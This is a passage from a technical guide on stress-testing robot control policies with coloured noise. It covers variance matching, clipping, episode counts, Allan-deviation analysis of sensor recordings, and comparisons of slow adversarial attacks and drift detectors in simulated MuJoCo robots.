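Noise sequences with different exponents β can be generated from the same random draws, although their values will generally differ. With the Fourier method, the tester draws the random strengths of the waves once and rescales them for each β. *Fade to... Red?* generated its example sequences of every colour from a single white one. In a 1,000-step episode, white and pink noise made this way have a correlation of 0.74, so many of the same pushes arrive at the same moments.

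Sharing draws can make the comparison more precise. Let $Y_P$ and $Y_W$ be 1 if an episode fails under pink and white noise and 0 if it does not. Over $n$ pairs of episodes, the difference in failure rates has the variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(Y_P) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_W) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_P, Y_W)\Big]$$

If the same episodes tend to fail under both colours, the covariance is positive and the variance falls. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, giving both versions of each run the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. In 22 pairs of runs, the correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one of the training goals, pairing made the confidence interval for the effect on output per person ten times narrower. A robot's failures probably correlate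 less strongly, because a small difference can decide whether it falls. If the correlation is negative, pairing gives a higher variance than independent runs.

The policy's own randomness needs a seed too. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran a fixed robot policy three times from each simulator seed. In four sets of tests, the three outcomes were not all the same on 39 to 60 percent of the seeds, because the policy chose its actions partly at random. When those choices were also seeded, the three outcomes matched on all 100 seeds checked.

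Identical code can give different results from one run to the next. In the same study, eleven rounds of the same test produced success rates spread over 14.5 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a spread of about nine points, or somewhat more because each seed appeared three times. The cause is unknown, so alternating the colours within one batch is safer than running all the white-noise episodes first.

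A null control checks the test software by running the same procedure as a real test but changing nothing. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes a robot's situation in the middle of a task, includes such runs, which must reproduce the baseline. The equivalent control for a noise test is to set the amplitude to zero and check that the machine moves exactly as it does without the noise code.

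### Variance after clipping

Motors and sensors have limits, so the disturbance that reaches the machine may differ from the one the tester generated. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the policy commands 0, 99.8 percent of the noise's variance remains after the motor applies its limits. If the policy commands 0.8, the motor cuts off any noise above +0.2, so 62 percent of the variance remains and the noise averages −0.045.

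Clipping can affect pink noise and its shuffled, white version differently, even though both contain the same values. Clipping the noise alone would affect both equally, but the limit applies to the command plus the noise, and the command depends on the noise. When pink noise pushes to the right for a long time, a good policy commands a push to the left, which keeps the total further from the limit. It cannot do this for white noise, whose pushes are too brief to counter.

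The tester should record the disturbance that actually arrived,

$$d_t^{\text{eff}} = \mathrm{clip}(a_t + d_t) - \mathrm{clip}(a_t)$$

and compare its mean and variance across colours. If they differ, rescaling the noise would be a poor remedy, because the clipping depends on the policy's response. It is better to repeat the comparison at an amplitude at which fewer than about 1 percent of steps reach the limit. A difference that persists there does not come from clipping.

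Episodes that end early create a similar problem, because the steps before a crash are not a random sample of the planned noise sequence. The tester should also check the variance of that sequence over its full length.

### Misleading results

If the variance is not matched, the effect of stronger noise can be mistaken for an effect of correlation. In Mysore's experiments, for example, unscaled AR(1) noise with a correlation of 0.9 had 5.3 times the variance of its fresh draws. The cart with $k = 1$, whose error variance does not depend on colour, spends 2.7 of every 1,000 steps beyond a limit of $3\sigma$ when the variance is matched, but 191 with unscaled AR(1) noise.

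Failing to scale AR(1) noise can also make a benefit look smaller than it is. For the overreacting cart ($k = 1.9$), the error variance is about 90 percent lower with correctly scaled AR(1) noise than with white noise, but only 45 percent lower when the AR(1) noise is unscaled.

Short episodes can remove the slow variation the test is supposed to examine. For example, if a machine falls only after three seconds of pushing in one direction, a two-second test cannot make it fall. Length also mattered in the ecological models, where the effect of distribution shape was clear over 10,000 steps but undetectable over 30.

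Running the test at two lengths, such as 20 and 80 seconds, is a useful check. Longer episodes give the policy more time to fail, so failures per minute is the right comparison. If failures occur at a constant rate, a policy that fails in 5 percent of 20-second episodes will fail in about 19 percent of 80-second episodes, even if slower waves have no effect.

Mean return can hide failures as well. Suppose a complete episode earns 1,000 points and a failed one earns half as much. If 2 percent of episodes fail under white noise, the mean is 990. If 5 percent fail under pink noise, but its smoother motion raises every episode's return by 2 percent, the mean is 994.5. Pink noise then looks slightly milder, although it causes two and a half times as many failures. A robustness test should report the failure rate first and the return second.

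### How many episodes

Failures are rare at the amplitudes of most interest, so the test needs many episodes. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent episodes per condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means that four out of five such experiments would detect the difference. For rates of 5 and 2 percent,

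$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.0196)}{0.03^2} \approx 585$$

Huang's drone tests used 50 episodes per condition. With that many episodes, by the same formula, a failure rate of 6 percent would have to rise to about 26 percent for an equally reliable result.

Robot studies often have even fewer trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives 10 to 60 as typical, because people have to reset the scene after each one. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which reports results from ten trials, lists a 95 percent confidence interval for every possible number of successes. With no successes in ten trials, the interval for the true success rate still extends to 28 percent. By the same calculation, a policy that doesn't fail in ten episodes could still have a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

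Pairing episodes can reduce the number needed to distinguish a 5 percent failure rate from a 2 percent one. About 254 pairs are enough if every episode that fails under shuffled noise also fails under pink noise, but the test needs about 585 if the outcomes are unrelated.

The analysis then uses only the pairs in which the two conditions disagree. Suppose that in 585 pairs, 24 episodes fail only under pink noise, 7 fail only under the shuffled copy, and 5 fail under both. If order made no difference, each of the 31 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 7 would occur 0.3 percent of the time.

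On hardware, 585 pairs of 20-second episodes take six and a half hours, not counting resets. A sequential test can shorten this by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. The method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. An ordinary significance test is not valid when repeated after every episode until the first positive result.

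Graded scores can require fewer trials than pass-or-fail results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) provides a sequential method for such scores. For a drone, the score could be the largest tilt in each episode, but the tester should check that it agrees with the failure count.

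The unit of analysis is the episode, because steps within an episode are correlated. The feedback loop correlates the errors even when the noise is white. A test with 585 episodes of 1,000 steps therefore has 585 trials, not 585,000. For AR(1) noise with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive values, 1,000 consecutive values contain about as much information about the mean as 54 independent ones.

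Episodes may not be independent either. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials can be correlated through a shared setup or operator, or through continuous operation. For instance, battery charge or motor temperature could affect a whole afternoon's results. Episodes flown by one policy also share that policy's weaknesses, so they can support conclusions about that policy, but conclusions about a training method require several policies from separate training runs.

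It also helps to choose the main comparison in advance, such as pink against shuffled noise at one amplitude picked from pilot runs. Testing six amplitudes separately at the 5 percent level would give about a 26 percent chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent.

### Choosing a spectrum from recordings

The sweep over β shows how a policy responds to different colours of noise. To judge whether the policy will fail in use, the tester also has to know what disturbances the machine will meet. The best way to find out is to record them, for example by measuring the wind at the site or logging the output of a motionless sensor.

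Sensor engineers usually analyse such recordings with the Allan deviation. The underlying Allan variance dates from 1966, when it was a measure of the stability of atomic clocks, according to a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. To calculate it for a gyroscope, which measures rotation speed, an engineer leaves the sensor still for several hours and cuts the recording into blocks of length $\tau$. If $\bar{y}_k$ is the average reading in block $k$, the Allan variance is half the mean squared difference between neighbouring averages:

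$$\sigma_A^2(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{y}_{k+1} - \bar{y}_k)^2\big]$$

The Allan deviation is its square root. The engineer repeats the calculation for longer and longer blocks and plots the results on logarithmic axes. Noise with a $1/f^\beta$ spectrum gives a straight line with slope $(\beta-1)/2$:

| Noise | Slope | Effect of longer averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | −1/2 | Neighbouring averages become more alike |
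| Pink | 0 | No change |
| Red | +1/2 | Neighbouring averages drift apart |

The line for pink noise is flat because doubling the block length makes the calculation sensitive to frequencies one octave lower, and every octave of pink noise has the same power. *On the measurement of frequency and of its sample variance* gives the exact Allan variance of an $h/f$ spectrum, which is $2\ln(2)\,h$ at every averaging time.

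Gyroscope data sheets call this flat floor bias instability. Following IEEE standards, Blum and Dambeck (2020), in *Analytical Assessment of the Propagation of Colored Sensor Noise*, define bias instability as flicker noise (pink noise) up to a cut-off frequency. MathWorks' *Inertial Sensor Noise Analysis Using Allan Variance* uses the same definition. The floor lies at $0.664B$, where $B$ is the bias instability coefficient.

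A flat stretch in a real plot does not prove that the sensor has pink noise, however. White noise contributes a falling line and red noise a rising one, so their sum has a minimum with a nearly flat bottom. *Perspective* (2025), a paper on quantum sensors, writes the contributions to the Allan deviation as $A/\sqrt{\tau}$ for white noise, $D\sqrt{\tau}$ for red (with $D$ in place of the paper's own letter) and $C$ for pink. The minimum is at $\tau = A/D$ and has the value

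$$\sqrt{2AD + C^2}$$

MathWorks' example, a six-hour recording of one gyroscope, shows how large this effect can be. The estimated white coefficient $A$ is 0.0126, and the estimated red coefficient corresponds to a $D$ of 0.000052, with rotation in radians per second and time in seconds. White and red noise alone would produce a minimum of 0.00115 at an averaging time of about four minutes, and the reported floor is about 0.00133. They could therefore explain roughly three quarters of the floor's variance, and the pink noise would be only about half as strong as the floor suggests.

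*Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data* (2023) criticises reading each noise source off a separate stretch of the Allan variance plot, because strong sources hide weak ones. Its method fits all the sources together and keeps the fitted curve above the data at every averaging time. This suits a stress test, where underestimating a disturbance is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

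Pink noise may be a very small part of a sensor's total noise. At 50 readings per second, the white noise of MathWorks' gyroscope has a standard deviation of 0.089 radians per second. Over a 20-second episode, its pink noise would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.003 radians per second and would contribute about 0.1 percent of the total variance. A test that gave pink noise the sensor's full variance would greatly exaggerate the sensor's drift. A realistic test would add white and pink noise at their measured strengths. The matched comparison is still useful for testing whether noise colour matters to the policy, but not for predicting how often this sensor would make the policy fail.

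Blum and Dambeck's results also support using white noise for short runs. For each of four gyroscopes, they calculated how long navigation could continue without outside corrections before pink noise added 1 percent as much position error as white noise did. The times ranged from 11 to 245 seconds. Drones that receive satellite positions every second would go uncorrected for far less time than that.

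Other sensors drift sooner. *Enhanced Design and Characterization of a Wearable IMU for High-Frequency Motion Capture* measured an accelerometer whose noise was white only up to averaging times of about 0.1 seconds. The deviation then levelled off, and beyond one second it rose as it does for red noise. A 20-second episode is long enough for all three ranges to matter. Simulators may leave out the drift. In *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026), an underwater simulator's original motion sensor produced almost pure white noise, while more than nine hours of data from a real sensor also showed slow drift.

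The colour also depends on where the tester measures it. Many machines estimate their tilt partly by adding up gyroscope readings, which turns white noise in the readings into a random walk in the tilt. Without corrections from another sensor, the white noise of MathWorks' gyroscope would produce a typical tilt error of

$$0.0126 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.056 \text{ radians}$$

or 3.2 degrees after 20 seconds. A policy that receives the estimated tilt therefore faces red noise, even though the sensor's own noise is almost entirely white. The recording should come from the signal that the policy actually receives.

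### Reading the results

A finding of "no difference" needs a confidence interval. If both failure rates are about 5 percent, with 585 independent episodes per condition, the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimated difference, so a difference of 2 points could easily be missed. The table assumes matched marginal variance.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
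| --- | --- | --- |
| Pink noise causes more failures than its shuffled copies | Slow disturbances build up in the loop, or the policy follows slow sensor errors | Shuffle one-second blocks to find the time scale |
| Pink and shuffled noise cause equally many failures, and more than fresh white noise | Offsets or unusually strong episodes, not order | Subtract each sequence's mean and repeat |
| White or shuffled noise causes more failures than pink | The policy overreacts to fast changes, or one step beyond the limit counts as a failure | Repeat with a limit on the one-second average |
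| Failures peak at an exponent between 0 and 2 | The loop amplifies a middle range of frequencies most | Inject single waves of different frequencies |
| The difference disappears when clipping is rare | Motor or sensor limits | Compare the disturbances that actually arrived |
| The direction of the difference varies between policies | Each policy has its own weaknesses | Test more training runs |
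| No difference, with almost no failures or almost only failures | The amplitude is too low or too high | Change the amplitude |
| No difference, with a wide confidence interval | Too few episodes | Run more episodes |
| No difference, with a narrow interval and a moderate failure rate | Colour matters little for this policy, entry point and episode length | Try longer episodes and other entry points |

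## Slow failures that pink noise can also miss

A policy that survives pink noise may still fail under a slow disturbance, because a random sequence rarely contains the most damaging patterns. In a 20-second episode at 50 steps a second, two or three values of pink noise typically exceed $3\sigma$ in magnitude. But the noise's five-second average has a standard deviation of only $0.40\sigma$, so a push averaging $3\sigma$ for five seconds would be 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. A steady ramp up to $3\sigma$ is also very unlikely, because the slowest wave has a typical amplitude of about $0.5\sigma$. A strong wave at one particular frequency is no more likely, since each carries little of the power (0.4 percent at 1.8 Hz, for example). Noise of any colour that is generated in advance also cannot react to what the policy does.

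### Five slow disturbances on two carts

The cart from the section on feedback loops shows which of these patterns matter. One version is the sluggish controller ($k = 0.1$). The other adds a strong integral term, $k_I = 0.05$. Its gain from push to error is

$$|G| = \left|\frac{z-1}{(z-1)(z-1+k)+k_I}\right|, \qquad z = e^{i\omega}$$

which is zero for a constant push but rises to 20 at 1.8 Hz, so this cart tends to swing back and forth. Suppose that either cart fails when its error exceeds $28\sigma$. The table gives the largest error when every slow disturbance stays between $-3\sigma$ and $+3\sigma$:

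| Disturbance | Sluggish cart | Swinging cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant push of $3\sigma$ | $30\sigma$ | $12\sigma$, then back to zero |
| Ramp from zero to $3\sigma$ over 20 seconds | $30\sigma$ | $0.1\sigma$ |
| Sudden lasting change from $-3\sigma$ to $+3\sigma$ | $30\sigma$ | $23\sigma$ |
| Sine wave at the most sensitive frequency | $30\sigma$ (0.05 Hz) | $60\sigma$ (1.8 Hz) |
| Push in whichever direction the cart is already displaced | $30\sigma$ | about $77\sigma$ |

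All five make the sluggish cart fail, and the last two also make the swinging cart fail. Under pink noise, the error has a standard deviation of $7.1\sigma$ on the sluggish cart, where at most about one episode in 13 would fail, and $4.4\sigma$ on the swinging cart, where practically none would.

The last disturbance needs no knowledge of the controller. It changes direction each time the cart crosses its mark, which happens to be the rhythm that makes the cart swing most, and the error passes the limit within 0.4 seconds. No disturbance in this range can do much worse. The error is a sum of past pushes with weights $w_n$, so pushes of size $D$ or less can produce an error of at most

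$$D\sum_n |w_n|$$

The sum of the weights is 10 for the sluggish cart and 25.6 for the swinging one.

Part of the extra damage comes from greater strength, since a constant push of $3\sigma$ has nine times the mean square of the noise. If all the disturbances had a mean square of $\sigma^2$, only the sine wave would still cause a failure, with an error of $28.5\sigma$ on the swinging cart. Comparing the disturbances at equal range is still useful to a tester who knows how large a disturbance can get but not how it will vary.

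Motor limits make constant pushes and ramps more dangerous. If the motor can cancel at most $2\sigma$, a constant push of $3\sigma$ moves either cart $28\sigma$ in just over half a second. Pink noise could move a cart that far in one second only if it averaged about $2.6\sigma$ over that second, four times its typical one-second average.

### Attacks with a speed limit

In research on adversarial attacks, a second learning algorithm looks for the disturbance that harms a policy most. Until 2023, most such work limited only the size of each perturbation, so an attacker could reverse it completely from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, added a limit on how fast it could change. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the two limits are

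$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$. An attack on a single signal then needs ten steps to go from one extreme to the other, so it can still reverse fairly quickly. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the second limit has no effect.

The tests used five robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Liang and colleagues trained attackers from scratch against each finished policy, some with both limits and some with only the first. The strongest attacker on observations worked in two stages. A learned component set the direction in which to push the policy's output, and a second component calculated the observation error that would push it that way. They trained ten policies per method and task, and reported the average reward over 100 episodes for the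 policy with the median performance under attack.

One of the policies came from WocaR-PPO, a leading method that prepares policies for the worst observation errors within the size limit. These policies kept their balance under unrestricted attacks but tended to fall to one side under slow ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that a robot has more trouble balancing when an attack keeps pushing it in the same direction than when the attack alternates between left and right.

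The paper's method, GRAD, trains policies and attackers in alternating rounds. Each new policy trains against a mixture of earlier attackers, and each new attacker against a mixture of earlier policies. Training stops when neither side can gain much. Under slow observation attacks, GRAD policies earned on average 45 percent more reward than those from the strongest competing method. On Humanoid, the margin was 40 percent under slow attacks on actions and 17 percent under unrestricted ones.

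Some of that margin may come from training conditions. GRAD had trained against slow attackers like those in the test, and WocaR-PPO had not. GRAD also trained for 10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million for one group of competing methods. The WocaR-PPO policies were weak against slow attackers regardless of how GRAD performed.

### What the unrestricted search missed

Every slow attack also satisfies the size limit alone, so the unrestricted attacker could have used it too. For a fixed policy with expected reward $R$,

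$$\min_{\text{all attacks within } \epsilon} R \;\le\; \min_{\text{slow attacks within } \epsilon} R$$

An unrestricted attacker can also use any slow attack, so a perfect unrestricted search would do at least as much damage as a perfect slow one. But when Liang and colleagues varied the speed limit on attacks against a WocaR-PPO policy, the attack worked well at $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ and weakened as they loosened the limit. The freer attackers must have missed more damaging slow attacks. Liang and colleagues plausibly suggest that a good attack is easier to find among fewer choices.

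The result is therefore mainly about search. The policies had withstood only the attacks that the unrestricted attackers happened to find, and a speed limit led the search to others. This is a good reason to include slow attacks in a test set, but it is not direct evidence about random noise, because an attacker selects one harmful sequence from an enormous number and a random generator almost never produces that sequence. On the swinging cart, the worst sequence within $\pm 3\sigma$ causes an error 17 times the standard deviation of the error under pink noise. Liang and colleagues used a learned attacker on the actions because it does more damage than random Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise.

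### Later attacks

Slow attacks are not always the most harmful. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, tested policies that have to earn rewards without crossing safety boundaries. Each crossing adds to a safety cost. The table gives the average cost for policies without robustness training, under random errors, under an attacker that chooses each error independently to raise the cost, and under a slow attacker:

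| Task | Random errors | Independent attack | Slow attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball-Circle | 7.2 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| Ball-Run | 5.2 | 10.6 | 241.5 |
| Car-Circle | 0.2 | 25.6 | 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 54.5 | 282 | 30.8 |

The slow attack was by far the worst on Ball-Run but much milder than the independent one on Car-Circle. On Car-Run, even random errors led to a higher cost than the slow attack did. The 282 is the only cost in the published table without decimals, so it may be a misprint. The slow attack also had a different objective, which was to reduce the reward as well as raise the cost. Its speed limit grew during the episode by an amount proportional to the last perturbation, so the attack could get faster and faster.

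Training against slow attacks helped in this study too. On Ball-Run, policies trained with Xu and colleagues' method had a cost of 1.6 under the slow attack, compared with 241.5 for policies trained without robustness training.

Attacks that are correlated over time are not necessarily slow. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that bases each perturbation on the recent history of states and perturbations. It reduced rewards about 3 percent more than earlier attackers that also plan for future rewards. The perturbations were limited only in size, so successive ones could depend on each other and still alternate rapidly.

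Slowing an attacker down can also make its attacks more realistic. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. An ordinary learned attacker jumped between its extreme values, whereas the robot's real orientation errors seldom changed sign. The paper therefore penalized large weights in the attacker's network, which made its output change more smoothly with the robot's state. Both kinds of attack caused falls in simulation, but the smooth one was closer to errors the robot might meet. A sequence of small attacks also made the robot fall on flat ground under a policy that had been used in an underground robotics competition.

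Fixing one weakness did not remove the others. In a simpler demonstration, the attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but could push sideways in only one direction. After Shi and colleagues retrained the policy against these pushes, a new attacker that could push in both sideways directions made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first attacker could not.

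### Constant settings, ramps and waves on the same policies

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison of slow tests, changed the robot's body and surroundings instead of adding noise. For each simulated robot, it varied three properties, such as the mass of the torso and the friction of the ground. One test ran each policy at 1,000 constant settings, covering every combination of ten values for each property. Other tests moved the properties along a ramp or a cosine wave from a random starting point. In the test that was hardest to set up, a learned attacker could change the properties by at most a thousandth of their range per step.

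The table gives average rewards for policies trained with domain randomization, which varies these properties at random during training:

| Test | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 1,000 constant settings | 6,170 | 1,688 | 4,611 |
| Ramp | 5,290 | 1,419 | 4,307 |
| Cosine wave | 5,490 | 1,091 | 3,851 |
| Learned slow attacker | 4,986 | 1,642 | 4,380 |
| Worst constant setting | 2,211 | 245 | 1,318 |

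The worst constant setting did far more damage than any changing one, partly because it is the worst of 1,000 trials, while the ramp and wave results are averages over random starting points. The slow attacker also needed a whole episode of 1,000 steps to move one property across its range, so it may have reached the harmful settings late or not at all. Compared with the average over constant settings, which is a fairer baseline, the ramp reduced the reward by 7 to 16 percent and the wave by 11 to 35 percent.

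Testing the constant settings also takes less computation than training the attacker. With five episodes per setting, the grid takes at most five million simulation steps, needs no training, and can be run in parallel. The attacker trained for five million steps separately for each policy, and an ordinary training run of that length took 14 hours on Zouitine and colleagues' desktop machine. But with six properties instead of three, a grid with ten values of each would have a million combinations.

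Like Liang and colleagues, Zouitine and colleagues found that training against unrestricted changes prepared policies poorly for slow ones. On Hopper, a policy trained against an attacker without a speed limit earned 1,120 under the slow attacker, while one trained against a speed-limited attacker earned 2,511. They attribute the first policy's lower score to excessive caution, because it had been trained for sudden changes that never came. The WocaR-PPO policies failed differently, by losing their balance.

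### Drift that a detector misses

Some systems watch for drift and raise an alarm. The alarm and the policy can fail separately. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, trained PPO policies on four MuJoCo robots and gave each a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Large prediction errors should indicate that something has changed. From step 300 of each 1,000-step episode, Hong added an error to the velocity readings:

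$$\text{ramp: } \epsilon\,t, \qquad \text{sine wave: } \epsilon\sin(2\pi \cdot 0.01\,t)$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps since the drift began. Three types of detector checked the prediction error for unusual averages, variance or single values. All three detected ramps above a certain steepness, but none detected the sine wave at any of 16 intensities.

The ramp reaches $700\epsilon$ after 700 steps, while the sine wave never exceeds $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the ramp grew to 7 and raised the power of the prediction error on HalfCheetah to about 200 times its normal level. The sine wave left the error power roughly unchanged, which is unsurprising for such a small disturbance.

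Size may not explain everything, though. Ramps on HalfCheetah triggered an alarm above a threshold $\epsilon$ between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the detector's settings, which corresponds to a final error between 0.2 and 2.8. The largest sine wave had an amplitude of 0.5 and caused no alarm, so the most sensitive detectors may respond less to waves than to ramps. The detectors use squared prediction errors, which do not cancel, so Hong's explanation that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle cannot be the whole reason.

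Hong reports detection rates for the sine wave but no rewards or falls, so these results don't show that it harmed the policies. An undetected wave may be harmless. In *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system*, a policy coped with a wave without any alarm.

Ramps were more clearly dangerous on Hopper. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the robot fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector raised an alarm. But Hopper also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, so part of the problem was an unstable policy. HalfCheetah and Ant did not show this pattern of falling before the alarm.

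Some detection benchmarks include tests that cannot measure control failures. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) gradually changes the robot's dynamics over 200 steps in one test and applies a sudden, lasting shift to its observations in another. The policy controls the robot during the first test, but in the second the benchmark alters the sequence of states without running the policy on it again. The second test can show whether a detector notices the shift, but not whether the robot would fall.

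The best detector also depends on the pattern. According to *OOD-RL-Bench*, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their sum crosses a threshold, suits a ramp, while methods that compare single observations with normal ones catch the sudden shift almost perfectly. In Hong's experiments, however, CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95 percent of cases without drift, because the world model's errors varied too much even then.

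### Choosing among slow tests

The cheapest slow tests need only a few episodes for each size and direction, because they contain no randomness of their own. A learned attacker is at the other extreme. The slow tests differ as follows:

| Test | Cost | Realism | Failures it finds best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant offsets | Low | Good for miscalibrated sensors and steady wind | No integral action, too little motor power, sensor errors that the policy follows |
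| Ramps | Low | Good for wear and warming sensors | The size of error at which the policy gives way |
| Sudden lasting changes | Low | Good for a new load or a sensor that slips | Overshoot and slow recovery |
| Sine sweep | Moderate, since each frequency needs its own runs | Low, except for vibration and waves | Resonance |
| Learned slow attacker | High, with new training for each policy | Depends on its limits | Harmful combinations that the tester did not think of |
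| Pink noise | Moderate, often hundreds of episodes | Good where recordings show a 1/f spectrum | Sensitivity over a wide range of frequencies |

If a learned attacker finds no weakness in a policy, that proves little, because the search may have failed. Zouitine and colleagues checked for this by plotting the policy's reward while the attacker trained. The reward fell quickly and then levelled off, so more training of the same kind would probably not have produced a stronger attack. But training can also level off at a mediocre attack, as it evidently did for the unrestricted attackers in Liang and colleagues' study.

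Pink noise is the only test in the table that gives a failure rate for random disturbances. The other tests show that a particular pattern can break a policy, but not how often such a pattern would occur.

If a test set already has white noise and constant offsets, pink noise adds most when the policy can correct a constant error but responds strongly to slow changes. The cart with the weak integral term ($k_I = 0.0025$) is an example. Suppose it fails when its error exceeds $10\sigma$, and all disturbances have a mean square of $\sigma^2$:

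- Under white noise, at most about one 20-second episode in 60 fails.
- Under a constant push of $\sigma$, the error rises to $7.5\sigma$ and then returns to zero, so the cart passes.
- Under pink noise, the error is beyond the limit 7 percent of the time.

This cart would pass the first two tests, but pink noise would reveal the problem. So would a sine wave at 0.4 Hz, with an error of $14.5\sigma$, or a push that suddenly reverses from $-\sigma$ to $+\sigma$, with an error of $15\sigma$. Either needs only one episode, but the sine wave works this well only near the right frequency, and the reversal only if the first push lasts long enough for the integral term to cancel it. Pink noise doesn't require choosing a frequency or a push duration.

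For the sluggish cart without integral action, pink noise adds much less, because a constant push of $\sigma$ already produces an error of $10\sigma$. The same is probably true of the imitation policies that followed a constant sensor error, and an offset tests those more directly. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming robustness specify which changes they tested. For slow disturbances, that means giving the pattern, duration and size.
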